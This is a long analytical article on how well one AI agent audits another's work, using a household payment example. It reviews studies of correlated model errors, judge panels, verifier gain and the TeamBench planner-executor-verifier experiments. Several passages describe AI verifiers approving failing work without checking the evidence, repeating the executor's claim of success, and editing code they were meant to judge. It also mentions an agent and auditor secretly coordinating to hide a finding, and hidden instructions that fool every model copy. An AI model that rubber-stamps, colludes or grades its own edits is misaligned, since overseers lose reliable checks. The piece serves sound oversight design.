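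| The agent and the auditor secretly coordinate to hide a finding | can't detect it | the obvious route for coordination is gone |

With their assumed numbers, the internal audit finds and reports 5.9% of the faults of the first two kinds that the agent missed, and none of the other two kinds. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a cause common to the whole model family, so *g* is 9%. Both agents then miss the same 9.01% of faults, which means the auditor catches only 9.9% of the agent's misses. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, which reduces the share to 5.9% (0.6 × 9.9%).

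The 90% and the 60% are assumptions. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied them within limits they considered plausible, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. They warn against quoting these figures as expected detection rates for a real system. The calculation also leaves out anything the human team would find by its own testing. The zeros are more certain because they don't depend on either percentage, but follow from the premise that an operator can alter the logs without leaving a trace.

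Comparing ways to improve an audit is more useful than the 5.9% figure alone. Under the same assumptions, replacing the internal team with an outside firm that uses the same model family raises detection of the first two faults to only 8.9%, even with better records. Keeping the internal team but giving it different components and protected records raises detection to at least 51.6% for every kind of fault. For the household, this suggests that a second company's auditor adds little if it runs on the executor's model.

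That internal team has an overall grade of only 1, yet it does better than an audit that scores 2 on every axis. The latter finds as little as 45.8% of some kinds of fault. A supplier should publish all three scores because the single grade leaves out too much.

### Twenty-seven programs

Concern about shared errors predates language models. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then choosing the output by a vote among the versions. Estimates of this method's reliability assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

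Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

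Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight did. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have failed together on about 127 cases. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so attending the same one didn't explain the result. The students had made the same subtle mistakes separately. For example, to test whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student checked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. About half of all the faults found occurred in more than one program.

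Knight and Leveson stress that they tested a single, fairly small problem, and that their result doesn't make the method useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that in the same experiment, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some single programs. A partly dependent auditor can therefore still be worth having, but multiplying two small miss rates together doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often both checks will miss an error.

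Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems in which failures must be extremely rare. The question matters in practice again because AI has made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

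### Hard cases

Two agents can fail together without sharing any component. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this with two coins that don't affect each other. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25% because the same condition changes the odds for both.

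For software, the condition is how difficult a case is. If two agents find the same cases hard to the same degree, the chance that both miss is

P(both miss) = *p*² + the variance of the difficulty,

where *p* is the average miss rate and the difficulty of a case is the chance that an agent misses it. Suppose 90% of rule-breaking payments are easy to spot and each agent misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, such as payments to a fraudster who has taken over the builder's email, and each agent misses 55%. Each agent's average is still 10%. But together they miss 3.25% instead of 1%, which is a correlation of 0.25 between agents that have nothing in common. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a system that would need five program versions if they failed independently needs seventeen once difficulty varies.

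A correlation measured between pairs of agents doesn't show what share of faults every agent would miss, which complicates the common-cause model. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate a correlation of about 0.44 for a panel of models from several vendors, based on a study in which nine AI judges were worth about two independent ones. With a 10% miss rate, that correlation is consistent with every agent missing the same faults up to 4.6% of the time. It also fits a model in which difficulty varies smoothly and no faults are certain to be missed by every agent. Nine agents would then all miss 0.94% of faults instead of 4.64%. Telling the two models apart would require testing at least three agents on the same faults. A hidden instruction that fools every copy of a model is a plausible cause of misses that adding copies wouldn't reduce, while more reviewers may catch some of the other faults that agents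 miss together.

Deliberate variety works better than hoping that separate teams or models will happen to differ. Littlewood and Miller (1989) show that when teams must use different methods, their programs are likely to fail in different ways. Littlewood argues in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that, in theory, such programs can fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. Suppose the executor misses 55% of one hard tenth of the cases, the auditor misses 55% of a different tenth, and each misses 5% of everything else. Each misses 10% overall, but they both miss only 0.75% of cases, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Pairing a language model with fixed code is a natural way to try for this. The model can read the builder's email, and the code compares the account numbers regardless of what is in the email.

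### Checking what nobody flagged

When several reviewers approve a payment, their agreement gives no direct evidence about what they all missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) illustrates this with three hypothetical AI reviewers who nominate 200 of 1,000 conference submissions, of which human experts accept 120. If the reviewers' choices are at all positively related, the small overlap between them implies that they missed at least 150 other good papers. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would find at most 30 of these. If experts instead read 192 of the papers that nobody nominated, they could expect to find at least 36 good ones and could estimate how many remained.

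*Multi-Agent Screening* adds that the fourth reviewer might be much cheaper than the random sample, since experts would have to read only its new nominations. But the random sample can reveal a kind of error that no reviewer looks for.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated US food-assistance payments and counted the jurisdictions that brought payment errors down to a target. AI-only review got 21 jurisdictions to the target when the AI flagged every error it could detect. Combining AI with ordinary human review got 25 there, even when the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, because the human reviewers also found kinds of error that the AI couldn't.

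The household can do the equivalent by choosing a few approved payments at random every month and comparing them with the original bills and the bank statement. Reading only the payments the auditor flagged would not uncover the missing premium.

### What the auditor saves and what it costs

The fourth premise was that the losses an auditor avoids exceed its costs. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 payments, of which 40 break a rule. The auditor has a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10%:

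| | Breaks a rule | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor stops it | 28 | 96 | 124 |
| Auditor allows it | 12 | 864 | 876 |

Fewer than a quarter of the payments the auditor stops are bad, but the auditor can still save money. Using the earlier invented costs of $300 for a bad payment and $10 for a wrong rejection, it prevents $8,400 of losses, while its wrong rejections cost $960. The net saving is $7,440, before subtracting the costs of delay and misplaced trust.

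Ignoring those two costs, the auditor pays for itself when a bad payment costs more than about 3.4 times (96/28) as much as a wrong rejection. A payment to a fraudster easily exceeds that threshold, but a transfer between the household's own accounts that causes a $25 overdraft fee doesn't, since 28 of those fees total $700. It would make sense to use a strict auditor for payments to other people and a simple balance check for the rest.

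Shared errors raise the threshold. Suppose the supplier measured the 30% on planted errors, but the auditor allows 80% of the mistakes this executor actually makes. The auditor then stops only eight bad payments, so a bad payment has to cost 12 times as much as a wrong rejection.

Frequent wrong rejections raise it further. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a review system for AI-written code caught 76% of bad changes but rejected 66% of acceptable ones. An auditor with those rates would hold up about 634 good payments to stop 30 bad ones, and the household would probably switch it off.

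### When misplaced trust turns a gain into a loss

The calculation so far compares the auditor with no review, but the household may have been reading the payments itself. Suppose it used to catch 30 of the 40 bad payments and miss 10. If it keeps reading as carefully after installing the auditor, and catches three quarters of the 12 that the auditor allows, three get through. If it stops reading, all 12 get through, two more than before.

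In the second case, the auditor prevents $8,400 of losses, but the household no longer prevents the $9,000 it used to. Wrong rejections cost another $960, so the net loss is $1,560. The household saves about eight hours of reading, at 30 seconds per payment, but it would have to value that time at nearly $190 an hour to break even. With these numbers, and ignoring the time saved, the auditor is worth having only if the household still catches at least 43% of the bad payments the auditor misses.

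An AI reviewer can also check less and miss more errors when it is told that errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one Claude model check short financial briefs that another had drafted from company filings. Each brief contained nine figures, and the reviewer could look up the source of each one. Lijo planted one wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. When the reviewer was told the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

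The reviewer could still recognise errors as well as before, and it corrected the brief whenever it looked up a source that exposed the wrong figure. By the time values in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped, since 17.5% of the briefs still contained an error. The experiment tested only one model and used planted errors, but it suggests that the orchestrator shouldn't tell the auditor how reliable the executor has been.

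Checking an executor that rarely errs can waste money. In another of Lijo's tests, a cheap model drafted briefs and a stronger one reviewed them. The drafts contained no errors, so the reviewer corrected nothing, but the two models together cost 2.2 times as much as the stronger model working alone and took 3.2 times as long.

The household could in principle find out whether it has reached that point. At $300 per bad payment and $10 per wrong rejection, the auditor in the table stops paying for itself once fewer than about 0.5% of proposed payments break a rule. Lijo uses the standard result that after *n* checked cases without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. By that rule, the household would need about 630 carefully checked payments in a row without a breach. At 20 payments a month, that would take more than two and a half years, and the supplier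 would probably have replaced the executor's model before then.

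## How often language models make the same mistakes

The examples so far assume values for *r*, the correlation between the auditor's errors and the executor's. Since early 2025, researchers have measured how often models err together, mostly using exam questions and models that grade other models' answers. A few of the studies below involve agents' actions or simulated trades, but none involves payments.

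### Separating shared errors from shared knowledge

Two good models agree most of the time because both are usually right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of them. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of shared mistakes unless researchers correct for accuracy.

The simplest correction is to count only the questions that both models get wrong and measure how often they pick the same wrong answer. If a question has four options and one is correct, two models choosing at random among the wrong ones would match a third of the time.

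Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, keep all the questions and measure how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. For two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions, it is about 81.3%, because both are right on 81% of the questions and they pick the same wrong option on a third of the 1% that both get wrong. If the models actually agree on 90% of the questions, κ is about 0.46. The full version of κ also uses the probability each model gives each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

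Studies of judges usually mark each verdict right or wrong and calculate *r* directly.

None of these methods accounts for wrong answers that almost any model would be likely to give. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely models are to give the same wrong answer to each question. After this correction, the remaining excess agreement averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most similar in structure and 0.09 for the least similar pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. But the correction also removes the mistakes that nearly every model makes, which are the worst kind for an auditor to share.

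*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) takes the objection further, finding that estimates of excess agreement can virtually disappear depending on the baseline and on which models and questions the analyst includes. The choice of baseline doesn't change the household's losses, since a bad payment goes through whether the two agents missed it because of similar training or because it was hard to spot. It does matter when the household decides what to change, because switching to a new vendor can't make a hard case easier.

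### When both models are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards:

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if they chose at random | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of a shared developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
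| Effect of a shared base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Effect if both are well above average in accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

"Well above average" here means one standard deviation above average. On Helm, when two such models both err, they give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, even if they come from different developers. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. More accurate models again had more correlated errors, while the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

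Part of the accuracy effect may come from the questions. Strong models get the easy ones right, so their remaining errors are concentrated on questions with an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

Models with different brand names may be the same underlying model. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

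The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not mean that an auditor would repeat 60% of an executor's mistakes. An auditor that can only allow or block payments can be wrong about a bad one only by allowing it. The household therefore needs to know how often both agents are wrong at all.

Goel and colleagues also found that the more accurate models are, the more their mistakes overlap. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same band. Harder questions raised the overlap only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

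### Judges that favour similar models

A model that judges answers without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers to 8,707 questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%). Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy.

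Researchers disagree about whether judges also prefer a text because their own model wrote it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges from all four model families tested favoured their own family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a judge's own model. It also cites a test of 20 judges on answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) may explain some of the conflict. The bias is clearest when models judge the quality of free-form writing, and weak or absent when software can check the result. Checking a payment's amount and account number is closer to the second case, so favouritism probably matters less for the household than shared misunderstandings.

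### Nine judges worth two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the about 94% that Kohli's simulation predicts for independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

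Many of the sentences are ambiguous, so some shared "errors" are differences of opinion with the human majority. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 judges. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same sentences would be worth 5.8. Human disagreement about a pair accounted for only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall, although sentences can be hard for models without being hard for people. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46.

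In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) report a lower average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The extra judge explains almost none of the difference, since Kohli's nine would also be worth about 3.5 if their correlation fell to 0.20. The task doesn't seem to explain it either. Hossain and colleagues asked judges to choose the better of two answers, and Kohli's nine had a correlation of 0.44 on a similar task.

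The more likely explanation is that the ten judges were weaker. They were five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download), each used with two prompts, and they chose correctly only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Weak judges probably make more random errors, which coincide less often.

Hossain and colleagues also tested three much stronger and more recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on some of the same questions. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The trend that Goel and colleagues saw in older models seems to have continued.

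*SynthAVE* (2026) adds a larger panel, which checked labels for products in online shops with 21 combinations of model and prompt:

| Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli: the same nine, better of two answers | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
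| Hossain and colleagues: three frontier models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

A panel can still be useful at these correlations. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than every individual judge, though Kohli's panel mostly did no better than its best member. The correlation also predicts a panel's performance. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared predictions of the majority vote's accuracy on two benchmarks, using panels made of copies of one model. Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points, while those that used the measured correlation were typically off by less than 1.

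Low correlation isn't enough to make a good auditor, because an auditor that guesses would be almost perfectly independent of the executor. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the small models' errors were barely correlated with the frontier models' (0.07). Adding five small judges to six frontier ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

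### A different kind of model

If similar models make similar mistakes, a model with a different design might make different ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models on grading tasks, such as scoring students' essays and chatbots' replies. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

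One comparison used the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident in each of seven datasets. Language models had graded the same items, and 96% of their verdicts gave the same wrong grade as Jev. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have matched. For Decider, 86.5% matched, compared with 48% expected from independent errors. Using each developer's more expensive model hardly changed the result for Jev (94.8%) and lowered it somewhat for Decider (79.8%).

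The sample contains only confident errors, and many of them are debatable. Several people had graded 72 of the items that Jev got wrong, and they disagreed among themselves on 62. Even so, the new design didn't provide the independence one might expect. Training may be one reason, since Decider's developers started from a Qwen language model, and their published training code uses a close relative of one of the three judges to label examples.

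A model can repeat the same mistake every time it is asked a question, so asking again won't always expose the error. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), researchers put each question to a model eight times with the options in different orders. When GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two other recent language models gave the same answer all eight times, that answer was wrong in 18% to 22% of cases.

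### Checking one's own work

An auditor examines another agent's work, while the judges in a panel all answer the same question in parallel. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of checking in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* by having models solve problems and then check their own and other models' solutions.

The study covered 37 open-weight models from seven families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). None was a leading commercial model. The nine benchmarks included school and competition mathematics, Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense, and knowledge of science and social science. The main comparison used 21 models that had received further training to follow instructions or reason.

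Lu and colleagues measured the benefit of a check as

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy,

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The accepted answers then consist of 54 right and 12 wrong out of every 100, so precision is 82% and the gain is 22 points. If the verifier also accepted 90% of the wrong answers, precision would stay at 60% and the gain would be zero.

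Verifier gain describes a loop in which rejected work is sent back until the verifier accepts a result. When Lu and colleagues ran such loops with up to ten attempts, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well. It is also a fairer test of a verifier than accuracy. If 98% of the household's proposed payments are acceptable, an auditor that approves everything is right 98% of the time but has zero gain.

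Gains were largest when a model from a different family checked the answers, smaller when the checker came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Even across families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled those of the model they were checking.

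The strongest model families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from checking their own work. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already checked it while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families.

Verifier gain can't exceed the solver's error rate. If a model is right 90% of the time, checking its own answers can add at most 10 points of accuracy, but using it to check a weaker model can add much more. The cross-family averages include many weaker solvers, so some of their advantage may come from having more errors to find. Comparing false acceptances avoids that ceiling, although a strong model's errors may also be harder to spot.

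*Verification Mirage* (2026) addresses both problems, using questions about medical images. It looks only at wrong answers, hides which model wrote them, and adjusts for how lenient each verifier is and how convincing each model's errors are. Verifiers still accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models'.

But the size of the advantage depends on the model. *PROVE* (2026), another study of medical images, measured how well checks separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Self-checking scored 0.73 overall, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.82 when it checked other models' answers. However, GPT-5.4 also scored 0.80 when it checked its own answers, while the other models scored only about 0.65 when they checked theirs. Much of the benefit in that test may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better checker, not just a different model.

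Lu and colleagues found that mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles were easier to check than questions of fact, where the verifier needs nearly the same knowledge as the solver. R1 resembles the mathematics problems, but neither the first model nor a second one can settle whether a builder's new account number is genuine, because that is a question of fact.

### What a second vendor buys

Suppose the executor and the auditor each miss 10% of problems. The formula for shared errors then simplifies, and the auditor stops a share of the executor's mistakes equal to 0.9 × (1 − *r*). Applying it to the measured correlations gives a rough idea of what another vendor's model would add:

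| Study | Same family: *r*, mistakes stopped | Different families: *r*, mistakes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44, 50% | 0.39, 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 0.40, 54% | 0.42, 52% |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53, 42% | 0.34, 59% |

If the two agents' errors were independent, the auditor would catch 90% of the executor's mistakes. These percentages are only illustrative, because the correlations come from judges with different error rates working on different tasks. They suggest that changing vendors may raise the share caught by 17 points or not at all, and that the auditor would still miss at least two-fifths of the executor's mistakes.

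"Same family" here means related models, not one model in both roles. When one model fills both roles, replacing it in one of them is likely to help more. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors in two estimates from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. Whether the two models came from the same family made no clear difference.

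It may not be right to group models by developer. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had several OpenAI models identify the step where an agent's work went wrong. Two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than with the older GPT-5.5 and o3. Part of the difference was noise, because the older models often changed their answers when asked again.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews, which is closer to the household's choice. The reviews covered 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may reflect GPT-5.4's skill at finding errors as well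 as the use of a different model. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work.

Combining a model with fixed code looks more promising. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on agents' proposed actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. Two model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked, and 5.2% got past both, so each judge caught only about half of what the other missed. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% would have got past both. When one of these judges was paired with a set of fixed rules, only 1.3% got past both, close to what independence predicts. These were software actions and nobody was trying to evade the checks, but they are closer to payments than exam questions are. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a design for managing institutional investments,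 also recommends combining models from several developers with conventional optimisation software.

As with the day-old price feed, using a second vendor does not protect against false information that reaches both agents. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested this danger in simulated markets. They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that correctly followed the gap between a share's price and its true value. The remaining parts were more correlated among more capable models. Sharing a provider had no significant effect, although seven models give only 21 pairs to compare.

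Trading agents then received eight comments in every round, all falsely claiming that the displayed estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high. With neutral comments, every order moved the price towards the share's true value. With the false ones, only 68% of orders did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each simulated market contained only one of these models, so the experiment didn't test whether one model would catch another's mistake.

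## Experiments on teams with a planner, an executor and a verifier

Experiments on whole teams test whether one agent catches another's mistakes. The closest match to the household's software is *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 851 software and data tasks. Most are bug reports from open-source projects, and none involves a payment. A planner, an executor and a verifier (the paper's name for the auditor) share each task.

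### Who can read, act and approve

Telling an agent in its prompt that it is "the verifier" doesn't stop it from doing the executor's job. TeamBench therefore runs each role in its own container, a sealed-off environment that holds only the files and tools the role may use:

| Role | Can read | Can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | full requirements | send messages |
| Executor | a short brief, the project's files | edit files, run commands, send messages |
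| Verifier | full requirements, the project's files, the executor's test logs | send messages, give the verdict |

No single agent can read the full requirements, do the work and approve it. In the household example, the planner would have all five rules, while the executor would have only the instruction to move spare cash to savings. The auditor would have the rules but couldn't look up the balance itself. Similarly, TeamBench's verifier can't run tests and has to judge the work from the files and the executor's logs.

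A fixed script checks the result. The partial score is the share of checks that the work meets, and a task passes only if the work meets all of them. A verifier that approves work meeting nine checks out of ten has therefore made a false acceptance. This is strict, but a payment with the right amount and date is still a bad payment if the account number is wrong.

### What each role adds

Kim and colleagues ran the same tasks under five conditions:

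| Condition | Agents |
|---|---|
| Solo | one agent with the full requirements and every tool |
| Restricted | one agent with only the short brief |
| Full team | planner, executor and verifier |
| No plan | executor and verifier |
| No evaluation | planner and executor |

In the main comparison, Gemini-3 Flash filled every role on 155 tasks. Removing the verifier raised the mean partial score by 5.5 points, and adding the planner raised it by 2.4. The full team scored only 0.5 points above the solo agent, which could be due to chance.

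That average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. On the 20% of tasks where the solo agent did worst, the team scored 15.7 points higher, and on the next 20% it scored 8.8 points higher. On the rest it scored 6.8 to 10.1 points lower. The equal-budget study of teams found a similar pattern, but part of the pattern here is probably regression to the mean. The lowest group includes tasks on which the solo agent was unlucky, and any second attempt would tend to do better on those.

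A verifier can improve a team's result or make it worse. In one task, a project written in three programming languages wouldn't build, and only the full requirements named the correct file layout. The solo agent spent most of its turns on the wrong part and scored 0.45. The team scored 1.00, because the planner passed on the layout and the verifier rejected two attempts that broke the build. In another task, which involved a bug in the web framework Django, the executor wrote a patch that would have raised the score. The verifier then asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor broke an existing test while adding it.

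Verifiers did not generally lower the scores of other models. On a separate set of 90 tasks, seven of 13 models passed more tasks with a verifier than without one, and five passed fewer. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model, passed 37.8% with a verifier and 33.3% without.

Some of the team gains on those 90 tasks are hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 27.8% of tasks in a team and 7.8% as a solo agent, but it also passed 27.8% when it worked alone from the short brief. Having less information shouldn't help that much, so something other than a lack of teammates probably lowered the 7.8% score.

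### Bad work that verifiers approved

Kim and colleagues measured the verifiers' verdicts by testing three small models in every combination of roles. The resulting 27 teams attempted 25 tasks three times each, and 1,083 of the 2,025 runs produced a verdict. Of those 1,083 submissions, 778 failed the script's check, and the verifiers approved 384 of the 778 (49.4%). They rejected only 20 of the 305 submissions that passed.

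| Verifier | Bad work approved | Good work rejected | Good share of all reviewed work | Good share of approved work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36.3% | 3.3% | 21.9% | 42.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.1% | 0% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 77.0% | 18.6% | 43.2% | 44.6% |

The gap between the last two columns is the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues defined. It is 20.8 points for GPT-5.4 Mini but only 1.4 points for Gemini-3 Flash, whose approval was therefore much less informative and told a reader almost nothing. Since Gemini-3 Flash also did all the verifying in the 155-task comparison, the 5.5-point loss there mainly shows the effect of a very lenient verifier on a team.

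The script might sometimes be wrong, rather than the verifier. But the verifiers still approved 38.7% of the failing work on a subset of tasks whose marking had passed an audit.

Nearly half of the runs (942) ended without a verdict because of software errors, time limits or a verifier that hadn't finished. Counting every missing verdict as a correct rejection lowers the false acceptance rate to 22.3%. That figure is closer to what a household would experience if its gate blocks submissions that have no verdict. But the calculation treats all 942 submissions as bad, and a real gate would also block the good ones among them.

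Missing verdicts can go unnoticed for a long time. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes software that required models from three companies to approve each attempted proof of an open mathematical problem. In 10 of 12 checks, one model returned an error or an unreadable answer. The software recorded this as a rejection, so no proof could have passed, and nothing alerted the researchers. If a household's payment software had the same fault, no payments would go out, and the log would show ordinary rejections.

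Kim and colleagues found three recurring patterns in the 384 false acceptances. Some verifiers, most often Haiku 4.5, approved the work without opening the executor's evidence. Others, most often Gemini-3 Flash, repeated the executor's claim to have finished without comparing the work with the requirements. A third group tried to rewrite the code instead of judging it. A payment auditor could do the same by approving a transfer without fetching the balance, by copying "R1 holds" from the executor's summary, or by changing the amount and approving its own version. Ordinary software could prevent much of this. For example, the gate could block any approval unless the log records that the auditor fetched the balance after the executor made its proposal.

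### Lost details and blurred roles

Much of the planner's information didn't visibly reach the executor's work. In 792 runs on 15 tasks, the planner's messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but the executor's commands and their results contained only 24%. On average, 21% of the critical terms that the planner passed on appeared in those commands and results. The true loss is smaller, since an executor can follow an instruction without repeating its words. Still, the executor may leave the insurance premium out of a subtraction even when the planner writes "allow for the insurance premium", so the auditor should check that it was included.

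Enforcing the roles changed the agents' behaviour more than their results. Teams whose roles existed only in the prompt passed 42.7% of their runs, and teams with enforced permissions passed 40.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times in the prompt-only teams and 72 times in the enforced ones. Such edits would matter in a payment system even if the average result stayed the same, because an auditor that can edit a payment and then approve it could approve its own changes with nobody else checking them.

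Mixing vendors saved money but didn't clearly improve the work. The best mixed team passed 20 of its 75 runs (26.7%) at a cost of $20.52, while a team made up entirely of Haiku 4.5 passed 17 of 75 (22.7%) at $39.58. The ranking of the 27 teams changed considerably between repetitions. These two teams both used Haiku 4.5 as executor and verifier and differed only in the planner, so the comparison can't show whether a verifier from another company catches more errors.

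The mathematical proofs are weak evidence that a different model might catch errors the first one misses. Google's model approved three claimed solutions to the open problem that OpenAI's model rejected. Xu and colleagues would have announced a solution three times if they had relied on Google's model alone. But no expert has judged the disputed attempts, and a second check by Google's model might also have rejected some of them.

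### People in the same roles

Kim and colleagues also had 18 people do TeamBench tasks under similar conditions. In the mixed sessions, a person served as verifier for an AI planner and an AI executor.

| | One person alone | One person and two agents | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Median time | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Median number of actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
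| Sessions in which the verifier approved | no verifier | 16 | 11 |
| Sessions that passed every check | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average share of checks met | 80% | 79% | 60% |

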